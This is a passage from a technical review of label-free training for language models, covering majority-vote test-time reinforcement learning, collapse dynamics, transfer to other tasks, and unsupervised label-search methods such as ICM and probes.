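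Training goes through the same questions many times, from ten passes for MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) to 80 for the smaller and harder AIME 2024 competition. Each pass takes its votes from the updated model, so the labels can improve along the way. The table shows the accuracy of a single response before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
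| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

A model rewarded only for agreeing with the majority vote of its own answers can become more accurate than its original majority vote. On the AMC competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 percentage points higher than that of its original majority vote. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as it did when Zuo and colleagues trained it on the same questions with gold labels.

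Part of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36% of those of medium difficulty. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing for some reason besides weak mathematics, such as rambling without stating an answer. After TTRL, it solved 71% of the easiest problems, and its average response to them shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. On the hardest problems, its accuracy rose by only 17 percentage points.

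Zuo and colleagues attribute TTRL's success on hard questions partly to a "lucky hit". Early in training on AIME 2024, the majority vote was right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were right. Suppose that of 20 responses, four give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the other 15 give various other wrong answers. The vote picks the answer shared by the four, but the other 15 wrong responses still correctly get a reward of zero, so 75% of the rewards are right.

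However, that percentage makes the rewards look better than they are. The average reward is 0.2, so the four winning responses each have an advantage of 0.8 and the others have −0.2, before dividing by the standard deviation. Training on this question therefore promotes a wrong answer and discourages the right one as much as the other losing answers. Lucky hits alone can't explain how wrong votes lead to better answers.

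### How the leading answer takes over

He et al. derive how a majority-vote reward changes the distribution of a model's responses to a single question. They assume that training maximises the average reward minus b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. If the rewards are fixed, the best new distribution gives each response its old probability times e^(reward/b), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

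Responses with the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their probability is multiplied by e^(1/b). For all other responses the multiplier is 1. If the majority answer has a total probability of p, the total before rescaling is p e^(1/b) + 1 − p, and the new probability of the majority answer is

p′ = p e^(1/b) / (p e^(1/b) + 1 − p).

In other words, each full step multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/b). Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and e^(1/b) is 2:

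| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading answer | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Each other answer | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

This calculation doesn't use the gold label, so the leading answer gains the same amount whether it is right or wrong. The samples also disagree less with every step.

These are idealised full steps. Real training makes one small update between votes, so p moves only part of the way to p′. He and colleagues prove that p still tends to 1 if the same answer keeps winning the vote, every update makes that answer more likely, and the updates don't shrink too quickly. The result depends on measuring the penalty from the latest model at each step. If the penalty were always measured from the original model, the best value of p for the leading answer in the example would remain 0.57.

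The same pattern appeared when He and colleagues trained a model on one problem at a time, rewarding it for confident responses. On 22 of the 25 problems, the model's answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and only its confidence increased. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with gold labels. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote run at first matched or beat the gold-label run, but it later collapsed. The team varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of responses and the strength of the penalty, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes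 through the data.

Five self-generated rewards each produced a rise and then a fall, but they failed in different ways. Under majority voting and self-certainty, the fall was slow, with no collapse within the first pass. Rewarding the product of a response's token probabilities led to very short responses, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Two rewards that average confidence over tokens led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average.

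The number of training problems also affected stability. In 600-step runs, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He et al. suggest that training on a small set changes the model's answers to those problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that after 600 steps the model had moved about twice as far from its original distribution with 512 problems as with 32.

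A small set isn't always safe, though. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL with five models on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems (*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*). Training collapsed for two of the models. Those two started at 0.8% and 0.3% accuracy, so almost every vote must have been wrong. Of the other three, the model with the highest starting accuracy improved from 8.0% to 15.2%.

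Yet in another of He and colleagues' experiments, training on wrong votes helped. They chose 32 problems on which the model's most frequent answer was nearly always wrong and made up over 40% of the samples. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. They also trained the model separately on each of six problems where the most rewarded response was usually wrong. Each time, its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. These were the same two that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they weren't a random choice.

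### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

The calculation for a single question can't explain how a model improves from wrong labels. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue for studying the whole batch. For each question, training computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. It then adds up the gradients and uses the total to update the weights, which all questions share.

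A question's own label therefore has little effect on how the model learns to answer that question. Wilson and colleagues tested three models with batches of 64 to 128 questions and found that a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one larger batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 questions, but they estimate that the combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

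The quality of the combined update depends on how the errors add up. Suppose each of 100 questions pushes the model one unit in the right direction, and the 25 with wrong labels each add a sideways push of three units. If the sideways pushes point in unrelated directions, they add up like the steps of a random walk, to about 3 × √25 = 15 units, against 100 in the right direction. With 400 questions, 100 of them wrongly labeled, the sideways total is about 30 units against 400, so the relative error halves. But if the wrong labels all push the same way, the totals are 75 against 100 and 300 against 400, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the relative error.

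Wilson and colleagues' general formula has the same structure. The sideways error, relative to the update from gold labels, grows with the share of wrong labels, the size of each error and how closely the errors line up with one another, and it shrinks as the gold gradients line up more closely. A large enough batch makes the sideways error negligible, however many labels are wrong, unless the errors line up, in which case some of it remains at any batch size.

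To test this, Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine between updates, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Two updates from different questions never match exactly, even when both use gold labels, so the cosine between two gold updates is the fair standard of comparison. The last column estimates what the cosine would be with unlimited questions:

| Model | Gold and gold | Majority vote and gold | Estimate for unlimited questions |
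|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

The cosines of 1.01 reflect sampling error, since a true cosine can't exceed 1. For all five models, the gradients from majority votes and gold labels pointed in the same direction, as far as the data could show. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors on different questions lined up no more than the gradients from a random reward did.

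A second test held the number of wrong rewards fixed and changed only their pattern. Starting from gold labels on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues flipped some rewards at random. They then flipped about the same number by a rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. Every flip under this rule favours brevity. The estimated cosines with the gold update were:

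| Share of rewards flipped | At random | By the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The update still pointed toward the gold direction when 30% of rewards were flipped at random, but slightly away from it when the rule flipped the same share.

Cancellation probably explains only part of He and colleagues' results, because it needs many questions. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the gold signal starts to dominate at around 40 to 50 questions per batch. He and colleagues used 32 problems in one experiment and a single problem in the other, where there were no other errors to cancel against. The gain from that single problem may have come from habits that help on any problem, such as finishing with a clear answer. Training can strengthen these habits even when the rewarded answer is wrong. He and colleagues' own explanation is that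 sharpening carries over to other problems and helps where the model's confidence already matches the right answer.

The cosine measurements also exclude questions whose sampled responses were all right or all wrong, because gold rewards give no direction there. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this was 92 of 256 questions. A majority vote can still reward a wrong answer on a question with no right responses, and such questions would be more common after a shift to harder material.

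Even where the updates agree, gold labels produce a better model. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each kind of reward. On MATH-500, single-response accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority votes and 26.2 with gold labels. The accuracy of a vote among 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority votes, but to 84.5% with gold labels. In a ten-step comparison, doubling the batch did not close the gap. Majority-vote training mostly made single responses match the vote more often, although it also corrected some votes. Among the hardest test problems, 66 began with a wrong majority answer, and 13 of those ended with a correct one, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

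### How a shared habit can take over

He and colleagues found collapse only with larger training sets, which seems odd if larger batches help errors cancel. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation based on what problems share. In an extreme case described in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a model answers "0" to every mathematics problem and always gets the full majority-vote reward, because its samples always agree.

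In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, + and −. The log odds of + on problem i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv,

where uᵢ belongs to that problem alone, v is common to all problems and λ is the strength of the common part. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. If p is the probability of + and three samples vote, the average push that training gives to the log odds is

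F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

Each problem pushes v towards whichever answer is more likely. Suppose two problems lean in opposite directions, with p = 0.6 and p = 0.4. Their pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, so they cancel in v. If chance then nudges v slightly towards +, so that the probabilities become, say, 0.62 and 0.42, the pushes become 0.057 and −0.039. The net push is 0.018 in the direction of the nudge, so the nudge grows.

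When the leading answer is already very probable, the net push is back towards the starting point. If the probabilities start at 0.9 and 0.1, the same nudge moves them to about 0.907 and 0.108, and the pushes are then 0.069 and −0.075. When the leading answer's probability is below about 79%, the nudge grows instead.

This leads to a race. Each of N problems gets only 1/N of the training, so with many problems each one takes a long time to settle on its own answer. Every problem pushes on v, however, so v changes at a rate that doesn't depend on N. More problems give a common habit more time to grow before the individual answers become confident enough to resist it. Ding's simulations put the critical number of problems at roughly

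N = 2.6 / (λ²G),

where G is larger when the model starts out less certain. With λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 62% for the leading answers, G is 0.51 and the formula gives about 510 problems. The simulated threshold was 536. Its closeness to He and colleagues' threshold means little, since λ was Ding's choice and not a measurement from a language model.

The best evidence for the mechanism comes from a small Transformer that Ding trained to judge which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. With an ordinary design, the model became more likely to collapse as the number of problems grew. Ding then changed the design so that swapping the two groups always reversed the output, which removed any push common to all inputs. The redesigned model collapsed only after Ding added a common push back in.

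The theory was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. Predictions from the untrained state were on the right side of 50% in 71% of cases, but always predicting collapse would have done about as well. One network that the formula classified as safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

The two accounts can both be right. Wilson and colleagues compare updates early in training, whereas Ding follows feedback that builds up over a whole run, so a shared error could be tiny at first and decisive later. Wilson and colleagues found a hint of this in the errors from different steps, which had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and accumulated slightly faster than a random walk. But their runs were too short to show whether this accumulation leads to collapse.

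### Remedies and their limits

Taking more samples per vote reduces only the errors due to chance. In their study of vote reliability, Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a vote can go wrong: the model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a small sample may miss that answer by chance. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a vote among nine samples is wrong about 27% of the time, and a vote among 65 about 5%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, more samples make the vote wrong more often, about 73% of the time with nine samples and 95% with 65.

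Wang and colleagues respond by making smaller updates when the vote is close. They also save the responses to any question on which all samples agree, and train on those responses again if a later vote contradicts them. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, although in two of the 24 every method collapsed. The method can't help when a wrong answer wins clearly, because the vote then looks reliable.

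*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each vote by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps. If three responses give answer B and two give answer D, D wins when its responses are on average more than 1.5 times as confident as B's. The method also divides the responses into groups whose labels can differ, so that training doesn't reward a single answer every time. Qwen3-8B averaged 62.2% accuracy on four mathematics tests, compared with 58.2% with TTRL. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 28.2%, compared with 26.4% with TTRL, despite a small loss on MATH-500.

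Confidence weighting has its own risk because it favours confident responses on every question. Wilson and colleagues tested a related vote that picks the answer with the most total self-certainty. The estimated cosine between its update and the gold update was 0.975, slightly but measurably below 1. This is a small shared error, but nobody has shown how much it matters over a long training run.

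Zhang and colleagues split a response into steps and check, after each step, which of the sampled final answers the model gives the highest probability. A response scores well if its own answer is ahead after most steps and any exceptions come early. For example, if its answer is ahead after eight of ten steps and the last exception comes three tenths of the way through, the simplest version of the score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. On MATH-500, this reward, together with a bonus for exploration, raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 47.0% to 51.2%, close to the 51.8% reached with gold labels. But a wrong response would probably score well too if a misconception put its answer ahead from the first step.

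A more direct approach is to reward rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how large such a bonus must be. Suppose seven of eight samples give the same answer and one gives another. The bonus is c times −ln(share of samples), which is 0.13c for each of the seven and 2.08c for the eighth. The majority reward adds 1 to each of the seven. The rare answer's bonus is 1.95c larger, so it gets more in total when c is above about 0.51. If the bonus is added after the rewards are divided by their standard deviation, c has to be two to three times as large.

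The test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, chosen so that the initial vote was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps of plain TTRL, the model gave the same answer in at least 95% of samples on 66–79% of the eligible problems. That share was at most 2% when c = 0.6 was applied before the division, but 62–77% when it was applied after.

| | No training | TTRL | TTRL with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
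| Accuracy of one response | 35% | 48% | 37% |
| At least one of 32 responses right | not given | 56% | 71% |
| Accuracy when a separate model picks from 32 | 60% | 53% | 57% |

The bonus kept more right answers among the samples but lost most of TTRL's gain in single-response accuracy. For someone with a good way of choosing among responses, the untrained model was the best of the three. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, for a single question in isolation, a bonus that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep a right answer available but can't move it past a wrong one that started ahead of it.

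Ding tried a bonus for balanced answers across problems. In the small Transformer, the bonus stopped the model from giving every problem the same answer. But accuracy still fell to chance, because the model learned a different rule that balanced the answers but was unrelated to the task.

An outside check, such as running computer code, avoids this difficulty when one is available. Self-verification, in which the model judges its own finished answers, falls between majority voting and an outside check. He et al. tried it on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression with a given value, where checking is much easier than solving. The judgements became less accurate at around step 200 and then recovered, and the model kept improving throughout. However, the smaller base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction.

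Stopping early is the easiest precaution, but choosing when to stop requires labels. He et al. propose measuring how many training steps pass before fewer than 1% of a model's rewards are correct, and found that models that take longer to reach that point also gain more from training with gold labels. They describe the measure as label-free, but checking whether a reward is correct means comparing it with the gold reward, which requires at least some gold labels.

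### Shared errors after a shift

When the data shift, the share of wrong votes is a poor guide to whether majority-vote training will help, because two models with the same error rate can make different kinds of errors. If the model that answers 112 to 17 × 6 made an isolated slip, and its errors on other questions are unrelated, a large batch may still move it in the right direction. If it always carries one too many, it will also answer 136 to 18 × 7, and every such question will strengthen the same faulty habit.

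Some shifts are likely to make a model repeat the same error across many questions. A model that learned tax law before a change in rates will apply the old rate to every question that depends on it. A classifier that learned colour when the user wanted shape will mislabel new combinations of colour and shape according to a single rule. A shift that only adds unusual wording or longer calculations might instead cause many unrelated mistakes. Errors shared across questions within one model are different from false agreement between models. Comparing the model with a second one that also learned the old tax rate would not reveal that the rate is out of date.

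Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to fail where misconceptions are common, but they measured gradients only on mathematics problems, so their results don't show whether errors remain unrelated in a new domain. A user could look for shared errors by collecting a few dozen gold labels from the shifted data and comparing the wrong majority answers. If most of these answers come from the same outdated fact or faulty step, a larger batch or more votes won't remove the problem.

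## Do gains from self-generated signals carry over to other tasks and messier data?

Gains from self-generated signals usually carry over from one mathematics test to another, and sometimes to programming. On a broad test of knowledge, they shrink to a point or two. Most of this evidence comes from questions with one correct answer and no misleading hints in the prompt. In messier tests, related label-free methods often followed whatever feature stood out most to the model, even when it had nothing to do with truth.

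### From one mathematics test to another

TTRL trains a model on the same questions used to test it, so its headline gains are weak evidence of improvement on other questions. Zuo and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others. Accuracy rose substantially on all of them, so the model had not merely fitted the questions it trained on. But three of the four benchmarks consist of mathematics problems, so this is mostly transfer within mathematics.

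Scores on science questions were hard to improve, even by training on the questions directly. When Zuo and colleagues trained six models on GPQA Diamond, the changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 percentage points to a gain of 4.9. The same models gained between 7 and 40 points from training on MATH-500. One possible reason is that GPQA offers only four options, so a wrong answer is more likely to match a wrong majority vote and earn a reward.

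Self-Rewarded Training (SRT) also rewards a model for agreeing with itself, but the model is tested on problems it didn't train on. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), which introduced SRT, reports that the method initially did about as well as training with gold labels. Later in training, models learned to be consistent rather than correct, and risked collapse.

Wilson and colleagues compare such methods by how much of the gain from gold labels they recover:

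recovery = (score with self-generated signal − starting score) / (score with gold labels − starting score).

SRT recovered between 55% and 100% on four models. RESTRAIN, a 2026 method that adds penalties to training on the model's own votes, recovered 97% with Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over six tests. On the four mathematics tests alone, it recovered only about 80%. On the other two tests, which cover science and related subjects, RESTRAIN beat training on mathematics problems with gold labels.

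The recovery rate also depends on the scoring method. In Wilson and colleagues' own MATH-500 run, it was 90% for single responses but only 26% for a vote among 64 responses.

### From mathematics to code

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether gains carry over to other subjects. It uses Intuitor, a method whose only reward is the model's self-certainty. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, then tested them on mathematics, programming and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. For comparison, they also trained the same models with gold labels, and some of them with majority votes.

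The table compares these results with those of the other methods, with accuracy in percent. The SRT figures are approximate because Wilson and colleagues read them off a graph. LiveCodeBench tasks require working programs.

| Kind of test | Method and model | Training data → test | Start | Self-generated signal | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same questions | TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Three mathematics tests → the same tests | 35.3 | 65.0 | 62.0 |
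| Same collection | SRT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH → MATH-500 | 43 | 78.5 | 78 |
| Same collection | Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH → MATH-500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Other mathematics | SRT, Qwen3-14B-Base | DAPO problems → MATH-500 | 52 | 71 | 86.5 |
| Other mathematics | Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH → GSM8K | 67.3 | 79.2 | 82.6 |
| Mathematics and science | RESTRAIN, Qwen3-4B-Base | DAPO problems → six tests | 38.0 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
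| Code | Majority vote, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH → LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Code | Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH → LiveCodeBench | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Code | Intuitor, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH → LiveCodeBench | 2.6 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Code | Intuitor, Qwen2.5-14B | MATH → LiveCodeBench | 22.0 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Code | Intuitor, OLMo-2-7B | MATH → LiveCodeBench | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Many subjects | Majority vote, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH → MMLU-Pro | 37.7 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
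| Many subjects | Intuitor, Qwen2.5-3B | MATH → MMLU-Pro | 37.7 | 37.9 | 40.3 |
| Many subjects | Intuitor, Qwen2.5-7B | MATH → MMLU-Pro | 49.7 | 51.4 | 51.1 |

TTRL's lead over gold labels in the top row is misleading because TTRL trained on the test questions, while the gold-label model trained on separate mathematics problems.

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that Intuitor improved Qwen2.5-3B's programming, while gold labels and majority votes did not. They suggest that a reward based on the whole response encourages more careful reasoning than one based only on the final answer. The model's responses did become much longer with Intuitor, and hardly changed in length with majority votes. Wilson and colleagues' measurements also suggest that Intuitor teaches something slightly different from gold labels. After they controlled for response length, the estimated cosine between the Intuitor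 and gold-label updates was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen models, but only 0.76 to 0.79 for two Llama models.

However, Intuitor's advantage over gold labels on LiveCodeBench disappeared with the 7B and 14B models. On CRUXEval-O, which asks for the output of a given program, the 14B model still scored higher with Intuitor (56.0%) than with gold labels (52.0%). OLMo's score on that test fell from 23.8% to 21.5%.

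The 3B model's gain on LiveCodeBench also depended on the penalty for moving away from the original model. With no penalty, its score was 8.1%, below where it started. The three penalties Zhao and colleagues tried, from weakest to strongest, gave 9.0%, 15.3% and 13.0%, although accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed. They also used the middle penalty for training on gold labels, without tuning it separately, so gold-label training might have improved the model's programming with a different penalty.

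Much of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. Before training, the 7B model did worse on LiveCodeBench than the 3B model, though it is unlikely to know less about programming. A 1.5B model began at 0% because it produced repetitive text, and reached 9.9% with Intuitor. The gains on MMLU-Pro, the one test that didn't use a chat-style prompt, were under two points for every model. The 3B model reached 15.3% on LiveCodeBench whether it trained on mathematics or on 3,200 programming problems, which also suggests that it was learning a general habit. A model that already has such habits has less to gain, and Qwen3-14B went from 35.8% to 35.6%.

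The training recipe didn't transfer well between models. The 7B model tended to solve the given problem and then start an unrelated one, and training made this worse until Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and drew more samples. Llama-3.2-3B-Base's accuracy stayed near zero throughout training. Zhao and colleagues also warn that noisy training data, such as incomplete questions, can make the method fail.

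### Systems that write their own questions

Self-play systems write their own questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes programming tasks and tries to solve them, and learns from both roles. The tasks are to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right.

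*Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to models that rely on an external search tool to answer questions. One copy of a model writes questions that require different numbers of reasoning steps, and another copy answers them. As the answering copy improves, easy questions earn the writing copy less reward, which trains it to write harder ones.

Wilson and colleagues list R-Zero, another self-play system, among those that reward agreement between sampled answers. Such a reward would reinforce the answer 112 to 17 × 6 if most samples gave it, whereas running the multiplication as code gives 102 regardless of the model's answers. Success with *Absolute Zero* therefore shows that a model can improve without human-written questions, but not that it can improve without an outside check.

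Self-play may also fail to produce the questions that arise after a distribution shift. A model that learned tax law before a change in rates is unlikely to write questions about the new rates unless an outside source, such as a search tool, provides information about them.

### Searching for labels that fit together

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), from Wen and colleagues, works on judgements such as whether a claim is true or which of two replies is more helpful. It looks for labels with a high U(D), the score for how well a set of labels fits together. Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step:

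1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, favouring those with a logical connection to examples that already have labels. Sometimes pick an old one again, so that the search can correct mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of all the others.
4. If this contradicts an existing label, compare the consistent ways to label the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
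5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in the score and T is a "temperature" that decreases over time.

The last step helps the search escape a poor set of labels. With Wen and colleagues' settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being kept at the first step and 21% at the thousandth. On average, the search needed two to four steps per example.

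Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the labels. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the arithmetic task and Llama 3.1 70B for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and for Alpaca, a set of paired replies to compare. The table gives accuracy in percent. The comparison labels were correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they were the judgements of individual people:

| Task | Gold or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM labels |
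|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to an arithmetic problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

People were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts, so on that task ICM drew out an ability that human labels would have missed. ICM's labels were also more useful than gold labels with enough random errors added to match ICM's accuracy. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task.

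These results are strong evidence that a model can label data for itself, but they aren't evidence of transfer, because the test examples came from the same datasets as the unlabelled training examples. The datasets also suited the method, since the model already represented concepts like "true" and "helpful" clearly.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on a preference that nothing in the data revealed. They invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one did, and asked the model which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, and without labels no method could have. This is a practical problem because a set of labels can be highly coherent while reflecting some other idea of a good poem, and a user who looked only at the coherence score might not notice.

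In a larger trial, Wen and colleagues used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on high-quality human labels. Another of Anthropic's reward models, based on Claude 4 Opus, graded both assistants. On average they scored about the same, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

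The reward models were less evenly matched. With 5,000 pairs, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. On two very difficult sets of comparisons, it reached 66% accuracy, while most of the other reward models were close to chance. Self-generated labels may therefore be weakest on questions near the limit of a model's ability, where a user without labels most needs help.

### Features that stand out more than truth

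Wang and colleagues point out that no formal framework yet explains when self-generated pseudo-labels are reliable. For a new kind of data, the best guide is an experiment that reproduces its difficulties. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments on three problems missing from ordinary benchmarks: features more prominent than truth, unbalanced training sets, and questions with no factual answer.

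They tested methods that use less compute than ICM, but not ICM itself. In one of these, bootstrapped prompting, a model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels as a guide. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested probes, which read a model's internal activations. One kind is trained on pairs such as "this claim is true" and "this claim is false" to give the two versions confident and opposite scores. Another kind is trained on gold labels from an easy task, such as judging which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it will also work on harder tasks.

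For the first problem, they gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and asked which was right. They then added a line to the prompt in which a professor endorsed one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Less prominent features did less harm. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two.

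The professor is a problem because "the endorsed answer is right" is a consistent rule that picks exactly one answer to each question, as the truth does. A method that always chose the professor's answer would be right half the time. If a method with 80% accuracy switched to the professor's answer on a third of questions, its accuracy would fall to 70%, a drop about as large as the one Canavan and colleagues observed. Relying on professors is reasonable if they were usually right in the model's training data. It does harm when the data shift so that a professor's endorsement no longer indicates which answer is right.

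Majority votes that followed the professor would share an error, so a larger batch wouldn't cancel it.

Methods can follow the wrong feature even when the prompt asks for the right one, as in the coloured-shapes problem, where the user asks for shape but the method sorts by colour. Canavan and colleagues tested political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method mostly followed it. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, nearly every method still followed political leaning more closely than accuracy.

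These results slightly overstate how well the probes would work in practice. A probe trained without labels can separate claims into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Canavan and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the better score, which requires labels that a real user wouldn't have.

### Unbalanced training sets

Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of correct and incorrect examples, but real data may be almost entirely correct. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. Compared with training on balanced data, the probes trained without labels did much worse when every solution was correct, but about as well or better when every solution was wrong.

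The good result with only wrong solutions is surprising, because training first subtracts the average activation from each version of the claims:

adjusted activation = activation − average activation for that version.

Subtracting the averages is meant to remove the trivial difference between prompts that end in "true" and prompts that end in "false". But if every claim is wrong, all the "true" versions are false statements and all the "false" versions are true ones, so the subtraction should also remove the difference between truth and falsehood. The same argument applies when every claim is correct, and the probes did get worse in that case. Canavan and colleagues don't explain why the two cases differed, so users can't count on the same difference in other data. In many real datasets most examples are correct, which is closer to the case that hurt the probes.

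### Questions without a factual answer

A model may also receive questions that no fact can settle. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with value judgements, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership, and gave them to Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores and value judgements scores in between. They measured this with

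relative confidence = ½ Var(M) / Var(all),

where M is the set of scores for the mathematics and "all" is an equal mixture of mathematics and politics. If correct solutions score 1, wrong ones score −1 and every political claim scores 0, the result is 100%. If half the political claims score 1 and half −1, it is 50%, because the scores treat opinions as if they were as clearly true or false as arithmetic.

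Every method without gold labels for the mixed data had a relative confidence below 60%, even though some separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. If political and mathematical claims had the same average score, a relative confidence of 60% would mean that the political scores were 82% as spread out as the mathematical ones.

Canavan and colleagues interpret the low figures as overconfidence, but a low figure can have another cause. If every political claim in the example scored 1.2, the result would be 58% even though the scores didn't vary. Something similar happened with one of the probes, which had mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting is a clearer case of overconfidence, because it judged the mathematics well but was also confident about the value judgements. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between arithmetic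 and politics is unusually stark, so the failures may look different on data where answerable and unanswerable questions resemble each other.

### How far combining predictors helped

Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes in two ways, hoping that if one probe picked up the wrong feature, another might pick up the truth. The label-free version adds probes one at a time, reversing a new probe's scores unless it agrees with the existing group on more than half of the examples. This stops the probes from cancelling one another out, but if most of them respond to political leaning, their consensus will too.

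The other version gives more weight to probes that do well on an easy task with gold labels. The weights are proportional to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6. Canavan and colleagues also trained single probes on both the unlabelled hard examples and the labelled easy ones.

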